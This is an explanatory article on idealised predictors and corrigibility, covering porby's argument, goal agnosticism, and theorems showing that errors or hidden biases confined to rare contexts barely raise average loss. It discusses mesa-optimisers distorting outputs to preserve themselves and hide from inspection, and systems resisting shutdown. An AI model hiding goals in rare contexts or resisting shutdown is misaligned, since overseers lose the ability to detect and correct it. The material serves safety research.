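# Idealised predictors and trained models: learning the loss faithfully and training on a universal distribution

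## What is an idealised predictor, and why would anyone want one?

An idealised predictor is a hypothetical AI model that outputs, for every input, the correct probabilities of what comes next given only the data it learned from. The concept comes from AI safety, where it supports an argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict text. The argument is that a model that did nothing but predict could learn a great deal about the world, including how people plot and deceive, without having aims of its own. No real model is known to meet the definition, and researchers dispute how close real ones come.

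### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is" it might give 90% to "Paris" and divide the rest among thousands of alternatives. These probabilities are called a conditional distribution because they depend on the preceding tokens. To write a longer text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

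During training, the developers feed the model real text and score its probabilities against the token that actually followed. The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, about 10 bits for one in a thousand, and infinite for 0. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

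Log loss rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" the probability q has an average loss of

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

At q = 0.7 the average loss is 0.88 bits. It rises to 1.00 at q = 0.5, 1.10 at 0.9 and 2.00 at 0.99. The slope of the curve is zero only at q = 0.7. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if the true probabilities do best under it on average. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the model's score were the probability it had put on the right word, its average would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which keeps rising until q = 1, so the best policy would be to give a probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.7.

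Even a model that predicts the true probabilities loses 0.88 bits per guess, because the next word really is uncertain. A worse model loses more, and the difference is its excess loss (0.22 bits at q = 0.9). This equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the outcomes come from another. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training averages the excess loss over inputs, weighted by how often each appears in the data, so a bad answer to an input that never appears adds nothing to the loss.

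### Calibration and Bayesian updating

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Training on log loss tends to produce calibration as a by-product, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss, and this change is simple enough that training should already have made it. They tested the idea on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters with four sets of questions. For each question, they sampled many answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models trained only on text prediction were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

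Calibration is weaker than correctness. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes, a predictor that always gives the base rate can have zero calibration error but is useless for telling one case from another. The best predictor, the function with the lowest possible average log loss on the training data, also has to use everything in the input that bears on the answer.

A toy corpus shows how it does so. Suppose each record in the training data is a series of tosses of one of three coins. Half the records come from a fair coin, a quarter from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and a quarter from a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Each coin is an environment, meaning a process that generates sequences, and its share of the data is its prior weight. Suppose the input is "heads, heads". The fair coin produces that with probability 0.25, the heads-heavy coin with 0.81 and the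 tails-heavy coin with 0.01. We multiply each probability by the coin's prior weight and rescale the results to add up to one. The chances that each coin made the record are then 38%, 61% and 1%. Averaging the three coins' predictions with these new weights gives a 74% chance of heads next.

This is Bayesian updating. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method for scientific theories, weighting each theory by its prior and by how well it accounts for the data, then averaging the predictions of all of them. A network with the lowest possible loss on the coin corpus must output 74%, whether or not anything inside it resembles the calculation. With real text, the environments are kinds of document and author, and a prompt is evidence about which of them the model is continuing.

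A model that has had only this training is a base model. The chatbots that most people use have also been fine-tuned, often on human ratings of their answers, which pulls their probabilities away from those of the text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the usual finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that fine-tuning worsens their calibration even where it improves their accuracy. The case for predictors therefore applies primarily to base models.

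### porby's argument

The forum writer porby set out the ideal in 2023 in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry to a contest on corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The contest built on a 2015 paper that required a system to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, build only successors that also obey shutdown, and otherwise pursue its programmers' goals. These requirements are hard to meet because a system with almost any goal can achieve little once it is off, so it has a reason to keep running.

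porby's way round this is to start from a model with no goal beyond the present prediction. Suppose, for contradiction, that an idealised predictor did have a further goal, such as staying switched on. The goal could make a difference only through the model's outputs, and its outputs are probabilities. Somewhere the model would have to put 70% on a word whose correct probability was 60%, because that word made a shutdown less likely. But then its output would be wrong in a systematic way, and it would not be an idealised predictor. Every goal that does any work leaves a bias in some distribution, and the ideal allows none.

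This is logically sound and nearly true by definition. Researchers can use it to work out where a hidden goal would have to show up, but it gives no assurance that training produces a model without one.

The argument holds only if the predictor gives the correct distribution on every input and there is only one correct distribution. porby states the ideal in terms of calibration, which does not guarantee the first condition. A model could answer 70% to two kinds of question whose correct answers were 60% and 80%, and pass a calibration test on the two together while overestimating one and underestimating the other. For the second condition, porby excludes by stipulation the cases where several answers would be equally right, such as self-affecting predictions, whose publication changes the probability of what they predict. Bengio and colleagues point out that this problem also arises when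 a question assumes something with probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio, which in this case is zero over zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective and a hidden influence could determine which one the model gives.

Measured against the 2015 list, an idealised predictor neither blocks nor presses the shutdown button, because its outputs do not depend on the button. The ordinary software around the model can shut it down on command by no longer running it. The predictor does not meet the last two requirements as written, because it has no preferences about how its successors behave and does not maximise anything on its programmers' behalf. porby suspects that the second omission is an advantage, since a powerful maximiser tends to find the gaps in whatever goal people write down.

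### The character's goals and the model's

None of this makes the outputs safe to act on. If an idealised predictor is given the first half of a fraudster's diary, the correct continuation contains the next stage of the fraud. If a very capable one continues the notes of a brilliant saboteur, the plan it outputs might work. porby concedes that covertly dangerous instructions, if someone carries them out, harm the victims just as much whether they came from a predictor or from an agent that reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) had given a goal.

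porby does insist on distinguishing goals in the text from goals in the model. The saboteur is a character whose aims shape the continuation because the prompt called for a saboteur. A goal in the model would bias its predictions whatever the prompt. porby's *FAQ*, a follow-up post from the same year, illustrates the difference with chess. A predictor given the record of a game between strong players outputs moves aimed at winning, but the same predictor given a recipe to continue outputs text that has nothing to do with winning at chess.

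The saboteur's plan is equally dangerous either way, so the distinction matters mostly because it changes what happens by default. An idealised predictor plays the saboteur only if someone asks it to, or blunders badly into asking, whereas a system with a bad goal of its own pursues that goal unasked. porby adds a second benefit, which is that an idealised predictor has no goal that disguising its internal workings would serve. Researchers who examine the network while it writes out the saboteur's plan could therefore, in principle, find the ulterior motive represented openly.

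One commenter on the *FAQ* objected that a system with no goals also has no goal of avoiding accidents, so it might set off something vast and irreversible that no part of it had any reason to foresee. porby replied that this would be accidental misuse, a failure by people to narrow the system down to a sufficiently careful character. That reply is consistent, but it moves a large share of the safety problem from the model to its users. porby acknowledges the danger, and writes that people should treat a strong system of this kind as riskier than nuclear weapons.

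### Goal agnosticism

The *FAQ* calls this property goal agnosticism and defines it by two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction, where "negligible" means roughly the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash. Second, the system must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If it is described as a rational agent, it values only mapping inputs to outputs in the right way.

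porby shows why the definition needs both parts with a machine made of two programs and a switch. InertBot does nothing. DevilBot outputs whatever leads to the worst consequences. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, since what it does depends on the switch, yet half its settings are catastrophic. A broad language model is more like a switch with 10^500 positions (porby's figure, and only an illustration) of which one is DevilBot.

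An idealised predictor is goal agnostic only if it learned from sufficiently varied data. The *FAQ* considers a model that perfectly predicts one particular human in all conditions, and porby denies that it would be goal agnostic. Its probabilities would all be correct, but with a single character in the training data, running the model amounts to running that person, preferences included, so the character's goals can't be separated from the model's. Two people have fewer preferences in common than one person has alone, and porby expects that millions of people, together with computer programs and experimental logs, would have none in common.

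### Two related proposals

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine things a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent, and then ask what people could safely do with it if it were a predictive model of the world. They compare its training data to footage from a camera. The world produces the internet, someone collects and filters part of it, and the model predicts what this camera would record next. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has already recorded, and continues from whatever state of the world would best explain them. Like porby, they assume that each output is the best available prediction and that the model never chooses an output to make later predictions easier.

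Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with what to ask a predictor for. A prompt can only specify what gets recorded, which may differ from what is true. When they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote an essay explaining that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from a research organisation, it wrote that a full solution had been found, but this was only a prediction of a document that makes such a claim. Asking for research better than people can produce may also lead a good predictor to write as some future AI would, and that AI might be malign. Chess shows how the likely source of exceptional work can change: in 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from a human master, and by 2022 it most likely came from a machine. They therefore recommend prompts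 that point to human authors. They still regard prediction as the easiest goal they know of to train into a model, because it is so simple to specify.

Scientist AI, the programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would build a predictor on purpose instead of relying on language models to be one. In the 2025 paper, one component proposes theories that explain the data, and another calculates the probability of any answer by averaging over those theories. For Bengio and colleagues, a system has goals if it has arbitrary preferences. A classifier that counts errors on one class double has such a preference, while one trained on log loss does not. By their definition, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed.

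Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do not consider a perfect predictor of text good enough, because it repeats a popular myth wherever people usually repeat it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose relabelling the training data so that "someone wrote X" and "X is true" become separate statements, each with its own probability. They would also forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictions once people use them. Under further assumptions, they derive a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. So far they have listed requirements for the relabelling but do not have a finished algorithm for it.

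The two camps disagree about ordinary language models. Bengio and colleagues now hold that training on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. porby would reply that the drives belong to the characters the model writes. We can't tell from the definition of an idealised predictor which description fits a given network.

### What has to be true

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby writes that for the ideal to hold, the loss "must have been learned faithfully" and the training distribution must be "effectively universal". The loss is learned faithfully if the trained network gives the probabilities that minimise it, with no consistent bias away from them. A training distribution is universal if it includes, at some frequency, every kind of input the model could receive. Both conditions are necessary, because a network that matches its training data perfectly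 can still do anything on inputs the data didn't cover, and complete data don't help if the network hasn't learned them.

porby says plainly that real training guarantees neither, and lists ways in which the ideal could fail. Some of them concern gaps in the data. When a model has to predict something that depends on its own prediction, its answer can make itself correct, so the loss does not constrain the choice. If a model learns from text that it generated itself, a single odd example may be all the training that some region of inputs ever gets. Outside the data, two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may behave differently, and conceivably one of them would be goal-seeking there and the other not. porby's guess is that such differences would look like plain error, with no agent-like lean.

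A model's architecture could also make unwanted internal processes more likely. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at one token can store information for later tokens, which a simpler network with a single output per run could not do. Designs that let a model compute for as long as it needs leave more room for internal search. Such a search process, called a mesa-optimiser, might develop its own aim and distort the model's outputs to preserve itself. porby thinks this is unlikely, because the distorted outputs would raise the loss long before the process was capable enough to hide, but adds, "Being wrong about any of this would be important." The training algorithm may also matter. Gradient descent, the usual method, traces each error back to the parameters that caused it, whereas evolutionary methods score only the network as a whole and so might let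 an unwanted process survive. porby had proposed experiments on several of these points but had not yet managed to run them when the post appeared.

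## What do the two assumptions say, and what is lost when they hold only roughly?

porby gives both conditions in words and does not work out what happens when training comes close to them without meeting them. Every real network is in that position. In symbols the conditions are short, and they let us calculate how much harm a small departure can do.

### The assumptions in symbols

Suppose the developers build each training sequence by drawing an environment at random, according to the prior weights, and letting it generate tokens. Let M(x) be the probability that this procedure yields the sequence x. M is the Bayesian mixture, because M(x) is the sum of each environment's probability for x times its prior weight. A context h is the run of tokens so far. M(h) is the probability that a training sequence begins with h, and M(· | h) is the distribution of the next token after h. In the corpus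 of coin tosses, M gives heads a 74% chance after "heads, heads". Let Q(· | h) be the trained model's distribution for the next token after h.

Faithful loss learning means that

Q(· | h) = M(· | h) for every context h with M(h) > 0.

A universal training distribution is one in which

w > 0 for every environment that the model could meet,

where w is the environment's prior weight. Together these settle the model's answer everywhere. An environment of weight w adds w times its own probability to M, so any context it can produce has M(h) > 0, and faithful learning fixes the output there. Where M(h) = 0, faithful learning asks nothing of the model.

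porby's wording in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* is a little looser, since it rules out only systematic deviations. But training works on the loss, and the loss registers how large a deviation is, not whether it leans towards some end. To see what it does register, write the loss on a sequence x as

−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ M(x) + log₂ (M(x)/Q(x)).

Averaging over the training distribution gives

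expected loss of Q = H(M) + KL(M ‖ Q).

The entropy H(M) is the loss of the mixture itself, and no predictor can do better. The KL term is the excess loss, which we can call η. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from this decomposition and then use the chain rule to split the excess loss by context:

KL(M ‖ Q) = Σ M(h) · KL(M(· | h) ‖ Q(· | h)), summed over all contexts h.

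A third of the records in the coin corpus begin with "heads, heads". A model that predicted 50% there instead of 74% would be off by 0.18 bits in that context, which would add 0.06 bits to its expected loss.

For real text, developers can measure the expected loss but not its two parts, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about KL divergence in general, because it depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. The formula also holds for any set of weights, so the loss does not determine the weighting, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out. More computation can bring Q closer to M, but the people who collected the data determined M, so universality has to come from their choices.

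### Contexts that the loss barely registers

When M(h) = 0, the term for h drops out of the sum. In a small demonstration in *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt like "abaa" never occurs in training because it has an a after a b, but a model could still complete it so that the counts match. An ordinarily trained model did so for 43.7% of such prompts. They then trained two more models, one with an extra signal that encouraged matching the counts on these prompts and one with a signal that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but how often they matched the counts on these prompts varied widely. The 43.7% therefore came from the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather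 than others.

Rare contexts do appear in the sum, but with tiny coefficients. Take a context that accounts for one prediction in a million. Suppose the right answer there is 99% "yes", and the model says 1%. The divergence in that context is

0.99 log₂(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits,

which is a gross error. The average loss per prediction rises by 6.5 millionths of a bit. A model that answered 70.14% every time the truth was 70% would pay about the same price. A test set of 100,000 predictions would have a 90% chance of containing no example of the bad context at all.

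In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a follow-up to Li and Teng, Suwandi (2026) shows that if the total excess loss is η, the excess after a context of probability p can be as large as η/p. We can't improve this bound without further information about the model, because it is easy to construct a model whose excess loss all occurs after a single context.

Such errors can remove a whole ability. Language models can often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues took a simplified training distribution whose best predictor provably has this ability. They altered the predictor only on long prompts made of examples, swapping the probabilities of the two most likely answers so that it gets those prompts wrong. Longer prompts of this kind appear less often in the training data, so they could make the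 excess loss as small as they liked by altering the predictor only on sufficiently long ones.

### The penalty for approximate learning

Li and Teng wanted to know how much an excess loss of η can worsen predictions in one particular environment. They measure a predictor's cumulative squared error, which is the sum, over every step in the sequence and every possible token at that step, of the squared difference between the environment's probability and the predictor's. A single step can contribute at most 2. If the next token is certain and the predictor splits its probability evenly between that token and one other, the step contributes 1/2.

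A classical result bounds the error of the ideal mixture M. If an environment has weight w in the mixture, M gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the environment gives it. Taking logarithms shows that M's total loss, over a sequence of any length, is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the environment from the start. Squared error is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times KL divergence in bits, so the cumulative squared error is at most 0.69 log₂(1/w), or about 14 for an environment with a weight of one in a million. Because this bound holds even for an endless sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero.

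Now replace M by a trained model with excess loss η. The environment supplies a fraction w of the training sequences. In the worst case all of the excess loss sits in that fraction, and then the average excess inside it is η/w. Li and Teng prove that the cumulative squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

If η = 0.01 bits and w = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), the ideal predictor's term is 20 and the approximate predictor's total is about 10,500, excluding the constants. The table shows how the two terms grow for the same η.

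| Prior weight w | Ideal predictor: log₂(1/w) | Extra for an approximate predictor: η/w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 1,000) | 10 | 10 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) | 20 | 10,486 |
| 2⁻³⁰ (about 1 in a billion) | 30 | 10.7 million |

An η of 0.01 bits is also a generous assumption, because η covers a whole sequence, not one token. A model off by an average of 0.01 bits per token would have an η of 10 bits on texts of a thousand tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence of their trained models grew in proportion to sequence length in a graph-reasoning task.

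### Why the penalty is unavoidable

Li and Teng show that this upper bound is tight up to a constant factor by building a predictor that reaches it.

Suppose a deterministic environment always outputs the same fixed sequence of 0s and 1s, and let q be the probability that a training sequence begins with a chosen prefix of it. A new predictor matches M, except that after this prefix it treats the next N tokens of the fixed sequence as fair coin tosses. During training, each altered context comes up with probability at most q, and predicting a coin toss there adds at most one bit of loss, so the total excess loss is at most qN. In the chosen environment, the altered contexts come up every time, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. If the total excess loss can be at most η, we can alter N = η/q predictions, rounded down, so the extra error is about η/(2q).

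With η = 0.01 and q = 2⁻²⁰, N is 10,485 and the altered stretch contributes an error of 5,242. If a predictor guessed at random for only a thousand tokens after the prefix, its expected loss would rise by a thousandth of a bit.

For this to match the upper bound, q has to be close to w. It can't be smaller, because the environment always produces the prefix, but it will be much larger if many other environments produce the prefix too. The construction therefore needs an environment whose opening is rarely produced by others. Li and Teng prove that there are infinitely many of these under Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives every computable environment a weight that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. They consider strings of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are 2^m such strings and fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of the strings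 has no program that short. The environment prints that string and then zeros forever. Other environments rarely print the string by chance, so q stays within a constant factor of w. The penalty in such environments is of order η · 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program in bits.

Suwandi gives a formula for when rarity increases the model's error. The error in a context is multiplied by the environment's posterior probability there divided by its prior weight, w. This ratio is 1 at the start of a sequence, because every environment begins with the same empty context. It rises as the context identifies the environment and can reach 1/w. For the heads-heavy coin, with a prior of 25% and a posterior of 61% after "heads, heads", the ratio is about 2.5, and it can never pass 4. Rarity therefore adds no error when an environment looks just like the common ones until the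 last prediction. It does the most harm when the context identifies a rare environment, because the ideal predictor would have predicted accurately there.

### The average stays good

Li and Teng prove that the approximate predictor's extra squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, is at most (ln 2)η, which is only 0.007 for η = 0.01. In any context, M's prediction is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions. The average squared distance from a set of numbers to some other point equals their spread around the mean plus the squared distance from the mean to that point. The spread is the ideal predictor's own error, so the extra error from approximation is the squared distance between Q and M.

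This fits the rare-prefix construction, where the environment with an error of 5,242 has a weight of at most 2⁻²⁰ and so adds no more than 0.005 to the average. The model would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that drew its tasks in the same proportions as the training data. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do so well on broad benchmarks and so badly in some unusual settings. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on trained networks, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

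Most uses fall somewhere between the average and the single worst environment. Suppose that the environments in use have different weights from those in training, and none is more than C times as common as before. Then, by another of their theorems, the average squared error exceeds that of the best predictor for the new weights by at most

(ln 2)(√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

When C = 1, the bound reduces to the average case, and when C = 1/w, it is of the same order as the bound for a single environment. In between, log₂ C is the extra loss from having learned the wrong weights, which even an ideal predictor would incur, and Cη is the extra loss from approximation. With η = 0.01, the wrong weights add more loss than approximation does until the shift reaches about C = 1,000, beyond which approximation adds more.

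### Changing the data or the loss

The theorem gives developers a reason to oversample the tasks they care about. If an important family of tasks makes up one millionth of the data, a test on that family alone has C equal to a million, and the two terms are 20 and 10,000. If the developers collect or synthesise enough examples to raise the family's share to 5%, the terms fall to 4.3 and 0.2. The same reasoning applies to replay, which mixes old training data into fine-tuning so that the model doesn't forget. If 10% of the fine-tuning data are old, the terms for the old tasks are 3.3 and 0.1. With no old data, the bound for the old tasks is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee about them.

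These figures hold η fixed while the data change, which may not be realistic. Suwandi notes that a new mixture can be harder or easier to learn, so the inequalities do not show that changing the mixture improves a trained model. The guarantee also concerns the average over the family, and one unusual task within it still has only its own small share of the data.

Li and Teng sketch two ways to change what training minimises. If developers can label the training data by category, they can limit the excess loss in each category separately, for example by minimising the largest. The squared error in a category then depends on the excess loss there, not on that loss divided by the category's share. The model needs no labels once it is in use.

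The other idea is to raise each sequence's log loss to a power of two or more before averaging, so that a few very bad predictions raise the average more than many slightly bad ones. With squares, the penalty in a rare environment grows like the square root of η/w plus a term that grows slowly with sequence length, where η is now the excess in the squared loss. But log loss was attractive because it is proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities minimises the average loss, and the new score is not proper. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time, predicting about 59% minimises the average squared log loss. A model that learned this score faithfully would therefore not be an idealised predictor.

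### When someone acts on the predictions

So far, the environment alone has determined which contexts come up. An agent that plans with a predictor also chooses some of them through its actions, and Suwandi extends the theorems to that case. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's behaviour makes any context more common than it was in the training data. The penalty can then reach the order of κη/w, so the two kinds of rarity multiply.

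A planner also tends to choose actions that the model is wrong about. Suwandi gives an example in which an agent chooses a string of L binary actions. Every string leads to a reward half of the time, except the string of all zeros, which does so 25% of the time. The model predicts 75% for that string. If the training data came from random actions, each example contains the all-zeros string with probability 2^(−L), so for L = 20 the model's excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit. A planner that trusts the model still picks that string every time, because the model gives it the highest chance of reward. Even a model with no excess loss can mislead a planner about actions that the data never included.

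### Where the excess loss comes from

Li and Teng divide a trained model's excess loss into three parts. The representation error is the excess loss that remains even with the best possible parameters. Suwandi computes it exactly for a model that has to discard part of its context. If the data are a random bit followed by its copy, a model that has discarded the first bit when it predicts the second incurs one bit of excess loss every time, and further training can't reduce that loss. The optimisation error is the gap between the loss that training reaches on its data and the lowest loss the network could reach on them. The finite-sample error arises because the data are only a sample from M.

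For the finite-sample part, they prove that the chance of the KL divergence exceeding the other two parts by any fixed margin falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. Yet the expected KL divergence can be infinite, however much data there is. In their example, a learner models a fair coin by choosing between "always tails" and "heads one time in four". After m tosses, there is a 2^(−m) chance that every toss was tails. The learner then picks "always tails", which gives heads a probability of zero, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. Because this chance is positive for every m, the expected divergence is always infinite.

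The same thing happens in less artificial cases. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand and the learner uses observed frequencies. A sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of containing no instance of the outcome, in which case the learner rules it out. Chen and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that KL divergence can be too pessimistic a measure, since the learner is badly wrong about only one outcome in a thousand. They prove more generally that next-token training can keep the share of badly underrated outcomes small even where the KL divergence is huge. That is good news for most purposes, but the share again weights outcomes by how often they occur, so it gives little assurance about a rare event that matters a great deal.

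Li and Teng avoid the infinity by measuring the distance between Q and M in squared error, which can't exceed 2 per step. The expected average penalty is then at most the representation error plus the optimisation error plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. That term can shrink slowly, because its rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely training sequence. If that probability is 2⁻²⁰, the term only starts to shrink noticeably after more than 500 billion sequences. Real learning may be much faster than the proof guarantees. Their result also assumes that the model is given sequences no longer than those it trained on, and they leave longer ones as an open problem.

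### Judging the two assumptions together

Under exact learning, any positive weight w on an environment is enough for universality, because the ideal predictor's extra loss there is at most log₂(1/w) bits. That is about 40 bits for an environment that makes up a trillionth of the data and about 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth. Under approximate learning, the size of the weight matters more, because an excess loss of η on a whole sequence adds a further term, η/w. To keep that term below 20 bits for an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰, η has to be below about 20 millionths of a bit.

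It makes little sense to judge whether a corpus is universal enough without considering how closely the model has learned it, or vice versa. The two aims also conflict, because prior weights add up to one. If a corpus covers a million environments, their average weight is one in a million, and adding a new kind of data reduces the weight of the others. A developer who makes the data more nearly universal therefore needs a more accurate model to get the same guarantee.

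The two assumptions are incompatible when taken to the extreme. Suwandi considers a mixture that gives weight to every computable sequence of zeros and ones, and any predictor that a computer can run. From the predictor, we can compute a sequence in which the predictor gives each symbol a probability of at most 5/8. Because that sequence is computable, it has some positive weight w in the mixture. The predictor loses at least 0.68 bits on each symbol of this sequence, so its excess loss on sequences of length n is at least 0.68wn − 1, which grows without limit. A predictor built for one fixed length can still do well up to that length.

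This limits what we can infer from porby's argument that a hidden goal would have to bias some of the model's outputs. A bias that appears only in rare contexts can raise the average loss too little for anyone to notice, so a low average loss does not rule out such a bias.

The theorems also give no reason to expect it. Li and Teng bound the worst predictor with a given excess loss, and they construct an unusual one that matches the ideal until one particular string appears, then guesses. Real training adjusts parameters that many contexts share, so what a network learns from common text may carry over to rare text, as the counting rule partly did for Reizinger and colleagues. Or its errors may be concentrated in rare contexts, where it had the least to learn from. Suwandi writes that none of the results explains how a trained network behaves. A computer can run predictors that are nearly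 as bad as the worst case, but Suwandi's proof puts no limit on their size or running time. It is an open question whether such limits, or the learning procedure itself, would reduce the penalty.

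## Can a training distribution be universal?

In theory, a training distribution can be universal. Developers would have one if they could train on data drawn from the universal prior, which Li and Teng used to build their worst case. This prior gives positive weight to every environment that a computer can simulate. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as the basis of a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. Several groups have tried to approximate a universal training distribution.

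### Random programs

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. The machine reads the program one bit at a time and writes symbols that it can't later erase. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chances. The probability that the output begins with a given string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

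The sum includes each program only up to the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing x, so the same program with different endings isn't counted more than once.

We predict the next symbol by comparing the weights of the programs that agree with the data so far. Suppose that after "0101" only two programs matter. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 89%. This is the same Bayesian updating as in the corpus of coin tosses, with all programs in place of three coins. Programs can also use some of their random bits to simulate chance, so the mixture includes biased coins and every other random process that a computer can imitate.

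In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) hold that the computable environments include essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) replies that this is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate. He considers a more modest reading, in which nature may be uncomputable but people can only build computable predictors. A mixture of all computable predictors then does nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence, because its extra loss is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the weight it gives that predictor.

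### The error bound

Let μ be the true environment, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff proved that

Σ (M's probability − μ's probability)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where the sum runs over every step and every possible symbol, and averages over the histories that μ produces. This is the general bound for Bayesian mixtures with the weight set to 2^(−K(μ)).

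Suppose the environment is an endless, deterministic sequence of 0s and 1s whose shortest program has 100 bits. The predictor's total squared error is then at most 69.3. If its two probabilities add up to one, a step on which it gives the correct symbol a probability of p adds 2(1 − p)² to that total. It can therefore give the correct symbol 90% or less on at most 3,465 steps, and 50% or less on at most 138. Log loss gives a tighter bound for the second figure. The 100-bit program alone ensures that M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), so the total log loss is at most 100 bits. Each step at 50% or less adds at least one bit, so there can be at most 100 such steps.

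The bound does not restrict when the mistakes occur. All 100 could come early, while the predictor is finding the pattern, or some could come after a million correct predictions. If the environment involves chance, the bound limits the expected error. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein et al., 2026), a review of this research, points out that the bound gives no worst-case guarantee for an individual sequence.

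### Training on random programs

We can sample from M without calculating it by running random programs and keeping their outputs. A model that learned the loss faithfully on those outputs would become Solomonoff's predictor.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. Because there are infinitely many programs, some of which run forever, and outputs can be endless, they limit each program to L bits, s steps of computation and n symbols of output. As the three limits grow, the truncated distribution converges to M. They also show that the programs need not be uniformly random. Sampling from almost any computable distribution over programs still gives a universal mixture, provided that every finite program has nonzero probability and that the probability shrinks to zero as programs get longer. This is useful because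 most random programs print nothing of interest. A better sampling distribution raised their yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

Their language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions. A program can move along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, loop, and print the current number. They gave each program 200 memory cells and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping it once it had printed 256 symbols. They compared five architectures, including Transformers and LSTMs (an older design that carries a running memory along the sequence), each in three sizes. The largest Transformer had six layers, which is tiny compared with language models.

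Since nobody can compute M, they also needed a test with a known right answer. They trained the same architectures on sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter varies with the context. An existing algorithm, Context Tree Weighting, computes the best possible predictions for this source. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Log-loss training can therefore produce a nearly exact Bayesian mixture over a large family of environments, though this family is far smaller than the set of all programs.

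Larger networks predicted the program outputs better, and all of the networks had a loss below a rough upper bound calculated from shortened versions of the programs. The networks trained on program outputs were then tested on tasks they had not seen. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and LSTMs gained the most on the variable-context source. These gains show that some patterns carry over, but they are too small to suggest that the networks had learned to predict any computable sequence.

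The networks did worse on sequences longer than the 256 symbols they had trained on. At 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, even on the source where they had matched the best algorithm, while the LSTMs degraded less sharply. Context Tree Weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the Transformers failed because their positional encodings, which mark each token's position, took values the network had never seen. Sequences of 1,024 symbols had zero probability in training, so the architecture determined how each network behaved on them.

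### Later attempts with synthetic data

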